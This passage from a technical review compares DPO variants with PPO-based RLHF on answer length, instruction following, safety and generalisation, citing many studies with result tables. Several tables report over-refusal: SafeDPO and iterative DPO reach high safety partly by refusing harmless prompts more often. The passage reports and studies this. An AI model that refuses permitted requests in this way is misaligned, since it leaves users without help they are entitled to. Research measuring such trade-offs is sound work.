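For text, the best-documented behaviour that doesn't depend on the prompt is writing longer answers. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH dialogues and on human-ranked summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers were only about 5% longer than rejected ones in the dialogues and about 8% longer in the summaries. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and lower values of beta made them longer still. The loss depends on which answer won and sets no target length, so a slight preference for longer answers in the data can make the model's answers much longer.

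Park and colleagues correct for this by adding a length term to the margin inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer starts at a margin of 1, which reduces its weight from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. Training then relies more on the pairs in which the shorter answer won.

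The regularised models wrote much shorter answers, and at the same beta their win rates did not change significantly. Much of the added length evidently brought no benefit, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers. Among models with similar answer lengths, Park and colleagues found that low-beta models with regularisation had win rates close to 20% higher on the dialogues, and 15% higher on the summaries, than an ordinary DPO model with a beta of 0.5.

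But a length penalty makes answers shorter under every prompt, so it doesn't teach a model when to be brief. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports results for the AlpacaEval requests both with and without a word limit in the prompt, so we can check directly whether a model uses the instruction. The table gives the share of answers that exceed the limit. The prompts for the right-hand column didn't mention the limit, so a model that responds to the instruction should exceed it much more often there.

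| Model | Limit stated | Limit not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B base, SFT and DPO | 65.8% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 70B base, SFT and R-DPO ($\alpha$ = 0.1) | 45.0% | 48.6% |
| Llama 2 70B base, SFT and LIFT-DPO | 7.1% | 65.7% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 28.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, DPO | 15.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.0% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | 7.1% | 86.5% |

The length limit had almost no effect on the Llama 2 base model after SFT and ordinary DPO. Its answers averaged 216 words with the limit and 211 without it. This shows that DPO on general preference pairs did not teach the model to follow length limits. DPO may not have caused the problem, though, because the paper gives no figures for the SFT stage alone and the training pairs contained few instructions about length. R-DPO broke fewer limits, but its answers would have stayed within nearly as many if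 the prompts had not mentioned them.

Llama 3 8B Instruct could already follow word limits before DPO, and it still could afterwards. Llama 2 70B Chat stayed within the limit more often after DPO, but its answers to prompts without a limit also shrank, from 296 words to 218, so at least part of the improvement came from writing shorter answers in general.

LIFT-DPO is ordinary DPO with the word-limit pairs described earlier added to the training data. It cut violations to 7.1% without shortening answers to prompts that had no limit, which averaged 220 words, slightly more than after ordinary DPO. The model also followed stricter limits than those in training, most of which were between 50 and 300 words. When the researchers divided each limit by ten, which put nearly all of them below 50 words, the ordinary DPO model broke almost every one, while the LIFT-DPO model broke fewer than 10%. However,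 all the prompts used the same wording, and none set a minimum length.

The experiment also shows a weakness in length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores. The researchers moved one LIFT-DPO model's score between 23% and 29% by changing only the word limit in the prompt.

### Contrasting instructions as well as answers

LIFT-DPO and reverse preference optimisation put the contrast between instructions in the training pairs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, build it into the loss itself. Input-output preference optimisation (IOPO) starts with an instruction $x_1$ and a version $x_2$ with slightly different constraints, plus an answer that suits each, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The loss compares the two matching combinations with the two mismatched ones, and it simplifies to

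$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IOPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big([\hat{r}_\theta(x_1, y_1) - \hat{r}_\theta(x_1, y_2)] + [\hat{r}_\theta(x_2, y_2) - \hat{r}_\theta(x_2, y_1)]\big)\big].$$

Each bracket is the ordinary DPO margin for one of the instructions. If a policy favours $y_1$ by the same amount under both instructions, the brackets cancel and the loss stays at 0.693. So a fixed preference for long answers, or for any other feature of an answer, can't reduce this loss.

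The training instructions came from TRACE, a dataset of about 119,000 instructions that average four constraints each. The TRACE columns below give the share of held-out multi-constraint instructions for which GPT-4o judged that the response met every constraint. The IFEval columns give the share of prompts for which the response passed the strict check.

| Training | Qwen2 7B: TRACE | Qwen2 7B: IFEval | Llama 3.1 8B: TRACE | Llama 3.1 8B: IFEval |
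|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Instruct model) | 54.5 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 74.3 |
| SFT | 56.1 | 52.3 | 62.9 | 71.0 |
| DPO | 67.2 | 52.7 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| DPO loss on IOPO's data | 67.1 | 56.7 | 69.0 | 77.9 |
| IOPO | 68.9 | 59.9 | 70.7 | 78.2 |

Ordinary DPO did much better than SFT on TRACE, which resembles the training data, but it was only about half a point ahead on IFEval. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with system prompts. For Llama, both the SFT and DPO models scored below the starting model on IFEval.

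The fourth row matters most for anyone who wants to keep using DPO. It applies DPO's usual comparison between two answers under both instructions, so each answer is preferred under one instruction and rejected under the other. This change in the data accounts for 6.4 of IOPO's 6.7-point lead over ordinary DPO on IFEval with Llama, and for 4.0 of its 7.2-point lead with Qwen. IOPO's new loss adds the remaining 0.3 points with Llama and 3.2 with Qwen, but it needed twice as much memory as DPO and about 30% more training time.

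### Putting goals in the prompt

A prompt can also specify which goals matter most. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, added tags to prompts that specify a score from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. They trained Mistral 7B with SFT on examples with these tags, then applied DPO to pairs ranked partly by how close each answer came to the specified score. If the tag specifies a helpfulness of 3, an answer rated 3 can rank above one rated 5.

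The tags had a large effect. With the highest helpfulness requested, the model scored 7.11 out of 10 for helpfulness on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, and 3.37 for harmlessness on prompts designed to trick it into unsafe behaviour. With the highest harmlessness requested, the scores were 4.09 and 7.30. Ordinary DPO on the same data gave one intermediate result, 5.99 for helpfulness and 5.14 for harmlessness. Guo and colleagues found that ordinary DPO improves harmlessness but "lacks controllability", and suggest it may weaken the control learned during SFT.

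The method's overall average was 7.69, compared with 6.38 for DPO, but that figure combines three runs, each using the best tag for one benchmark. With one tag for all three benchmarks, the average was between 5.92 and 6.71. The main benefit is that a deployer can choose the trade-off, provided they know in advance which goal matters for a given prompt.

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, put relative weights in the prompt instead of target scores. During online training with their method, MO-ODPO, the policy writes two answers, a separate reward model for each goal scores them, and the answer with the higher weighted total becomes the chosen one. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the first answer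 wins by 0.76 to 0.48. With the weights reversed, the second wins by 0.72 to 0.34, so the policy can't favour the winner in both cases without using the weights.

A single PaLM 2 model trained this way produced an evenly spaced range of trade-offs as the weights changed, for both dialogue and summaries. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the answers, MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than the alternatives'. One alternative, reinforcement learning with the same kind of prompt, produced answers that changed less with the weights.

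Success depended on which weights were drawn in training. When Gupta and colleagues drew mostly extreme weights for the dialogue task, the policy learned to be either helpful or harmless, with nothing in between. For summaries, drawing mostly balanced weights led to nearly the same trade-off whatever the prompt specified. This resembles the nine-to-one mix, where too few training examples depend on the instruction. They caution that even with well-chosen weights, the prompt guides the outcome but doesn't guarantee it. The method also needs a reward model for every goal, so it loses some of DPO's simplicity.

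### Following safety rules that change

Numerical tags and weights are much simpler than the instructions in a real system prompt. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to follow safety rules written in ordinary language. For example, a game developer's rules might allow descriptions of violence, while another company's forbid them. The study reports results before and after DPO, so it shows what DPO adds to SFT when the rules vary.

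Each training request appeared with four sets of rules, some that allowed the content and some that didn't. GPT-4o and a version of it with most of its refusals trained away wrote the answers. A scoring system gave a large penalty for forbidden content, a medium one for failing to address the request, and a small one for risky but permitted content. Refusals therefore ranked above forbidden answers but below useful permitted ones. The 122,000 preference pairs were used first for SFT on the chosen answers and then for DPO.

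For the test, GPT-4o judged whether each answer was helpful and whether it obeyed the rules. The overall score adds the helpfulness of answers that obey the rules and subtracts that of answers that break them, and refusals count as zero. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Rules | Measure | Rules in prompt, no training | SFT | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Overall score | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.408 |
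| Seen in training | Helpful, obeys rules | 23.7% | 47.5% | 52.0% |
| Seen in training | Helpful, breaks rules | 2.0% | 17.2% | 5.2% |
| New | Overall score | 0.091 | 0.189 | 0.293 |
| New | Helpful, obeys rules | 14.7% | 40.4% | 42.8% |
| New | Helpful, breaks rules | 2.9% | 15.8% | 8.0% |

SFT made the model more willing to answer in general, even when the rules forbade it. DPO then cut the rule-breaking answers by more than two thirds on familiar rules while slightly increasing the permitted ones. A general change in willingness to answer would have moved both in the same direction, so the model must have become better at using the rules. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that DPO after SFT can improve conditional helpfulness in text.

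The improvement was smaller for rules about weapons, drugs and sexual content, categories that Zhang and colleagues had left out of training, but DPO still halved the rule-breaking answers there. General ability, as measured by MT-Bench, fell slightly over the whole procedure, from 8.36 to 8.19.

Human evaluators also tested the final model on 200 prompts that specialists had written for five realistic sets of rules. They judged 77% of its answers helpful and within the rules, and 8% helpful but against the rules. The model had particular trouble with requests that the rules only partly allowed, such as a request for two scenes when only one was acceptable.

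## Head-to-head experiments: DPO against reward-model RLHF

The first published comparison of DPO with reward-model RLHF favoured DPO. Later experiments with better-tuned PPO have mostly favoured PPO, by a wide margin on programming problems and a narrow one in ordinary chat. The results depend on how well the experimenters ran PPO, where the preference pairs came from and what the tests measured.

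### The original result in DPO's favour

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one, GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the preference labels, so the experimenters knew the true reward and could compare the methods' rewards at the same KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model. Errors in a reward model therefore can't explain the gap, and PPO was worse in these runs at optimising the objective the two methods share.

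In the summarisation experiment, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was trained to summarise Reddit posts. At a sampling temperature of zero, which makes the output as predictable as possible, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's fell much less.

In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries only 47% of the time when asked which one better covered the important points, but 54% of the time when the prompt also asked which was more concise. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because, with the first, GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. That choice is reasonable, but DPO's lead is not large,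 since rewording the prompt can reverse it in GPT-4's judgments.

The DPO and PPO models also summarised news articles without any further training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time, a wider gap than on Reddit posts.

For the dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the base version of Pythia 2.8B. They instead used best-of-128 sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of 128 answers, as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well or better. This is good evidence that DPO works for dialogue, but little evidence of how it compares with a well-trained PPO model.

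### Tuning PPO

After a short delay while people found suitable data and very low learning rates, as Lambert recounts, DPO became the most prominent method of its kind. By 2024 DPO models often led academic benchmarks, although ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO. Xu and colleagues suspected that academic PPO baselines were weak, and found three changes that improved them:

- Advantage normalisation puts PPO's estimates of how much better or worse than expected an answer did on a common scale within each batch, so that the raw size of the rewards matters less.
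- Larger batches average each update over more answers, which makes it less noisy.
- A moving reference model follows the policy slowly during training, so the KL penalty does not keep tying the policy to the original SFT model.

They added the changes one at a time. The dialogue column below gives the average score from a reward model not used in training. The other columns give the share of programming problems from the APPS dataset solved within five attempts.

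| Training | Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| Advantage normalisation added | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| Larger batches added | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| Moving reference model added | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

The changes greatly improved PPO on code, where the untuned version had scored less than half as much as the SFT model. They added almost nothing in dialogue, where untuned PPO already scored 0.706, well above DPO's 0.611. Poor tuning of this kind therefore can't be the whole reason earlier studies had found PPO weaker.

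GPT-4 also compared the dialogue answers directly. It preferred PPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and judged 28% to be ties. Excluding ties, PPO won 58% of the comparisons. Both methods beat the SFT model by much wider margins, DPO by 53% to 16% and PPO by 58% to 13%.

The gap was larger on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues chose the more helpful answer when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, whose answers look quite different from those in the preference pairs. The table shows helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset. Each indented DPO row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

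| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | -2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO | -4.19 | 55.4% |
| – with SFT on the dataset's safe answers first | -1.62 | 71.8% |
| – without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| – without pairs of two safe answers | -2.86 | 95.8% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO, with SFT on the safe answers first | 4.47 | 99.6% |

SFT on answers from the preference dataset raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points. PPO reached 99.5% without this step, presumably because it trains on the policy's own answers.

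The table also gives some reason to doubt that PPO's answers are more helpful. Xu and colleagues used the DPO model with 95.8% safe answers and a helpfulness score of -2.86 for their main comparison. All pairs of two safe answers had been removed from that model's training data, and only those pairs show which of two acceptable answers is more helpful. With those pairs included, DPO scored 2.46 for helpfulness, slightly above PPO trained from the Alpaca model, but only 80.8% of its answers were safe. PPO still had the better combination of helpfulness and safety.

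The most lopsided result came from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on public tests and submitted ten for hidden tests. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, which made it write meaningless fragments of code. The DPO training used correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not the model's own attempts.

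PPO's reward in this experiment came from running the programs against test cases, so this was not a test of reward-model RLHF. It is closer to an early example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The experiment shows that DPO can severely degrade a model's output on a difficult task, but PPO's success doesn't show that a learned reward model would have worked as well. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. On the introductory APPS problems, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama scored 29.4% after PPO and 30.0% after SFT alone.

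### The same preference pairs for both methods

Ivison and colleagues started DPO and PPO from the same model, Tülu 2 13B, and trained both on the same labelled pairs. For each set of pairs, they trained a reward model and then ran PPO on the prompts from that set. They also tuned the settings of both methods in pilot runs, which makes this comparison fairer than most. The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's.

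| Preference pairs | Overall | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Safety | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +0.6 | +0.7 | -2.0 | +0.6 | +4.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | +1.2 | -1.1 | -2.7 | +12.1 | +0.5 |
| HH-RLHF | +0.1 | +0.4 | -2.0 | -0.6 | +1.7 |
| Nectar | +0.3 | -1.0 | -8.0 | -0.7 | +6.6 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.2 | +1.6 | +2.2 | -0.1 | +1.8 |
| Average | +0.7 | +0.1 | -2.5 | +2.3 | +2.9 |

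PPO led overall on all five datasets, and its average lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant but small. Another PPO run with the UltraFeedback set-up scored 61.7 overall instead of the 62.2 used for this table, so single runs with the same set-up can differ by half a point. PPO's lead was most consistent in coding. Its average lead in safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena pairs, which had made the DPO model much less safe. Truthfulness was worse after PPO on every dataset except UltraFeedback.

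The choice of preference pairs mattered far more for instruction following than the choice of method. DPO's scores ranged from 46.6 with HH-RLHF to 52.8 with UltraFeedback, while the methods differed by 0.1 points on average. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) draws the same conclusion from Ivison and colleagues' headline gains of 8% from better data and 2.5% from using PPO instead of DPO. Those are the largest gains on particular skills, so their ratio is only a rough guide to how much each choice matters.

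The near-tie on instruction following probably hides a trade-off. PPO scored an average of 3.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1. The only other benchmark in the instruction-following average is IFEval. Since that average was only 0.1 points higher with PPO, IFEval scores must have been at least about 3 points lower after PPO than after DPO. So the PPO models were apparently somewhat worse at obeying checkable constraints in the prompt, even though judges preferred their answers.

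The longer PPO run described earlier may explain why. In that run, IFEval peaked after half a pass while AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, peaked after one pass. The PPO models in the comparison trained for one full pass, so they may have been past their best on IFEval. However, the longer run used a larger reward model, and IFEval may have peaked at a different time with the smaller reward models.

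Loosening the KL penalty had a similar effect. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest with the weakest penalty Ivison and colleagues tried, while GSM8K scores fell. Because GPT-4 was both labeller and judge, optimising harder against the reward model produced answers that the judge scored highly without making the model better in general.

A much better reward model improved the policy's overall score only slightly. When Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the reward model's score on RewardBench, a direct test of reward models, rose from 61.0 to 73.6. The policy's overall score rose from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Instruction following rose from 54.4 to 55.8, three points above the best DPO model.

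PPO's advantage in instruction following was larger with Llama 3 8B as the base model:

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 42.6 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 71.4 | 64.1 |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 56.0 | 69.6 | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 55.8 | 72.8 | 65.8 |
| PPO, 70B reward model, extra maths and code prompts | 53.0 | 62.4 | 58.9 |

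PPO's average score on this model was 5.6 points higher than DPO's, although a sentence in the paper says DPO did better. The lead is substantial, but it comes from one run of each method, and GPT-4 judges two of the three benchmarks in the average. PPO can also be fragile. In the last row, changing the mix of prompts to include more maths and code left the model worse overall than it had been after SFT, and its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6.

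### Iterative and online DPO

Unlike basic DPO, PPO uses both a reward model and fresh answers from the policy. Iterative and online DPO change only the source of the preference pairs, so they help separate the effects of these two differences.

In a round of iterative DPO, the latest model generates two or more answers to each prompt. A reward model, a judge model or a person picks a better and a worse answer, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The updated model then generates the answers for the next round. Online DPO does the same for every batch instead of once per round. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version in which a language model chooses between two answers sampled from the current policy. It uses the ordinary DPO loss, and the gradient treats the sampled answers as fixed data.

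Developers can also keep the SFT model as the reference model throughout, or replace it with the latest model after each round, as Xu and colleagues did. If they replace it, beta limits how far the policy moves in each round but not its total drift. *BPO* (2024) argues that the policy should stay close to whichever model generated the training answers, and reports better results from this than from the usual online methods, even when those used a high-quality reference model.

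Iterative DPO closed much of the gap between DPO and PPO in Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment. It raised the average reward from 0.611 to 0.678, a little over 60% of the way to PPO's 0.718. In GPT-4's evaluations, PPO won 42% of comparisons and lost 30% against DPO, but won 36% and lost 28% against iterative DPO. On SafeRLHF, four rounds of iterative DPO brought the share of safe answers to 99.9%, slightly above PPO, but helpfulness was only -2.96. A model that refuses too much would show the same pattern.

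Iterative DPO did badly on code. On the introductory APPS problems, it lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6% after SFT to 34.2%, even though the test cases gave almost perfect labels for its answers. However, not every chosen answer came from the model. It got five attempts at each problem, and when none of them worked, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset instead. On hard problems, the chosen program was therefore often one the model would have been unlikely to write, and such pairs tend to cause trouble for DPO.

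### Is it the reward model or the fresh answers?

Most of the evidence suggests that fresh answers matter more, and that the reward model is useful mainly because something has to label them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested this by using the same loss for online and offline training. They chose IPO, a relative of DPO that pulls the margin towards a fixed target $c$ instead of always trying to widen it:

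$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - c\right)^2\right].$$

An 11-billion-parameter model served as the annotator in place of humans. It relabelled four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations, and later judged the trained policies. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. Online training used a 770-million-parameter preference model, trained on the same pairs, to label new answers from the policy, so it had no extra information about the annotator's preferences.

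Online training generally did better than offline training at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and it reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The gap was widest on the summarisation and helpfulness datasets. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, so tuning can't explain the online version's advantage.

They then saved every answer and label from an online run, shuffled the order and trained a new policy on them offline. This policy saw the same answers with the same preference-model labels, but the answers no longer matched what it was writing at that point in training. On three of the four datasets, the results were little better than with the original offline pairs. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, they came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers need only be roughly up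 to date.

Tang and colleagues also built offline pairs from the final online policies, which had very high win rates, and had the large annotator model label them. Training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better, even though the SFT model's answers were worse. A developer using DPO offline should therefore start with answers from the model being trained.

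After offline training, the policy's implicit rewards ranked about 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly. The online policies ranked no more than about half correctly, yet they wrote better answers. This fits Mahadik and colleagues' finding that the loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide to chat quality.

Some of the problem seems to come from training the model to make rejected answers less likely. When Tang and colleagues trained only on the better answer in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, though the original offline pairs still lagged on most datasets. The gap shrank slowly as policies got larger, but it remained at 11 billion parameters. The study used T5 models, which were already old by 2024, and included neither PPO nor DPO, so it identifies a likely cause of the gap but doesn't measure its size in current systems.

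Human evaluations support the same conclusion. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Shangmin Guo and colleagues (2024) used a prompted language model to label fresh answers for DPO and two similar methods. People preferred the online versions' answers to the offline versions' about 66% of the time. The online methods also beat reward-model RLHF in several tasks, without training a reward model. But a large language model may be a better judge than a reward model trained on a limited set of pairs, so the win over RLHF doesn't show that DPO's loss is better than PPO.

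In the same study, changing the annotator's instructions easily changed what the policy learned. This gives developers a convenient way to steer a model, but it does not teach the model to adapt to the instructions in each prompt. If the annotator always prefers short answers, the policy will learn to be brief under every prompt.

Scores may also carry more information than choices between two answers. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) uses a language model's numerical ratings of newly generated answers instead of its preferences, and reports better results than both online RLHF algorithms and online versions of DPO-type methods. This would favour keeping some kind of reward signal, though not necessarily a trained reward model or PPO.

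### What newer comparisons have confirmed

Few papers since 2025 repeat the comparison with current models and a well-tuned version of each method. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an October overview, still cites Xu and colleagues' 42% to 30% result on Llama 2 7B as evidence of RLHF's practical advantage. Work on reward-model RLHF now often compares reinforcement learning algorithms with one another instead of with DPO. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, Qwen3 4B reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of 80.90 after training with a reward model. That is far above any of the DPO scores from 2024, but the starting model was also much stronger, and the experiment had no DPO baseline.

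Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, provide the closest recent match, because they train on a 30,000-example version of SafeRLHF. Their opponent is Safe RLHF, a more elaborate form of RLHF that trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then uses PPO to raise helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. SafeDPO does without both models. It starts from pairs labelled by helpfulness and edits them with three rules:

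- If the chosen answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If only the rejected answer is safe, the two answers swap places.
- If neither is safe, the pair is dropped.

For pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, the loss also subtracts a number $\Delta$ from the margin:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l) - \Delta\big).$$

With a $\Delta$ of 5, such a pair starts with a weight of 0.993 instead of 0.5, and the weight falls to 0.5 only once the margin reaches 5. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of unsafe answers for longer. In theory this doesn't change the optimum, because a safe answer always beats an unsafe one under these labels, so the best margin is already infinite.

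Both methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model. Five annotators rated two answers from each model to 100 test questions:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

The two trained models perform almost equally, so PPO's large advantage on this kind of data has not held up. The reason is unclear. After Xu and colleagues dropped pairs of two unsafe answers, their scheme produced the same labels as SafeDPO's three rules, and their DPO model then gave 80.8% safe answers. Kim and colleagues report about 97% on a similar automatic measure, and a high rate even with $\Delta$ set to zero. The scoring models and SFT stages weren't identical, but the difference suggests that Xu and colleagues' DPO runs could have been better, as they had suspected of other people's PPO runs.

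XSTest results show a difference that did not appear in the human ratings. The test contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

| Model | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, only pairs whose chosen answer is safe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
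| DPO, harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO gave no harmful answers, but it fully or partly refused 31 of the safe prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. Some of its extra safety therefore comes from refusing more often in general rather than from identifying dangerous requests more accurately. Ordinary DPO with harmlessness labels came within a few points of Safe RLHF on both measures. Changing the labels raised DPO's harmlessness from 14.5% to 81.5%, while Safe RLHF scored 3 points higher than that.

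*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) includes newer Qwen and Gemma models trained on HH-RLHF. It compares DPO with optimising a reward directly, starting either from the released Instruct model or from that model after further SFT. The figures are win rates against the original Instruct model, excluding ties, so they do not directly compare the two methods.

| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
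|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO, from Instruct | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward, from Instruct | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| DPO, after SFT | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward, after SFT | 73.8% | 75.9% |

After SFT, DPO had a higher win rate than direct reward optimisation with Qwen but a lower one with Gemma, so neither method wins consistently. Xu and colleagues' finding that DPO needs a starting model suited to the preference data is better supported. Without the extra SFT, DPO improved neither model, while direct reward optimisation clearly improved both. With it, DPO beat the Instruct models, but most of Qwen's gain came from SFT, and DPO added only 3 points for Qwen and 4 for Gemma.

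## Stress tests: unfamiliar prompts, over-optimisation and bad labels

A method that does better in an ordinary comparison can still fail in other conditions. What the model learns may not carry over to new kinds of prompt, and too much training may make it worse. Training may move probability to the wrong answers, or the labels may be wrong. Most of these problems can affect both DPO and reward-model RLHF, though not always for the same reasons.

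### Unfamiliar prompts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO, each applied to the same LLaMA 7B model after SFT on AlpacaFarm, a general instruction dataset. KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from answers individually marked as good or bad. All four methods used the same set of about 9,700 AlpacaFarm examples and 10,800 SafeRLHF pairs, each pair containing one safe and one unsafe answer. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer. Of the three sources of requests, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, only SafeRLHF resembles the training data.

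| Training | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 SFT answers, PPO's reward model | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

DPO and PPO held up best on the unfamiliar requests, and DPO was about as safe as PPO, unlike in Xu and colleagues' SafeRLHF experiment. Both models wrongly refused at most about 5% of ordinary instructions, so they didn't achieve this by refusing everything. But those instructions were plainly harmless, which makes them an easier test than XSTest's safe prompts that sound dangerous.

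On ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, rated DPO's answers at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer 66% of the time, against 59% for PPO and 61% for SFT. But it rated only 26% of DPO's answers at least as concise as the reference, against 56% for PPO and 49% for SFT. DPO's answers were also less concise than the SFT model's on familiar instructions, so the loss of conciseness looks like another change that doesn't depend on the prompt. Longer answers tend to be more complete, which may explain part of DPO's lead in accuracy and completeness. The judge agreed with human annotators on 98% of labels for harmful answers but only 63% of those for conciseness, so the safety figures are more reliable than the conciseness figures.

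DPO's good safety result did not hold for a second model. When Janiak and colleagues trained Qwen2 with DPO, it gave harmful answers to 7% of the SafeRLHF requests but to 42% of the requests in each unfamiliar set. KTO, which had done worse than DPO on LLaMA, gave harmful answers to 17% and 16%. They report no PPO results for Qwen2.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts and then tested it on news articles. They also tried GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt instead of using a value model. The figures are win rates against reference summaries, with GPT-5 nano as the judge:

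| Training, all on Reddit posts | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

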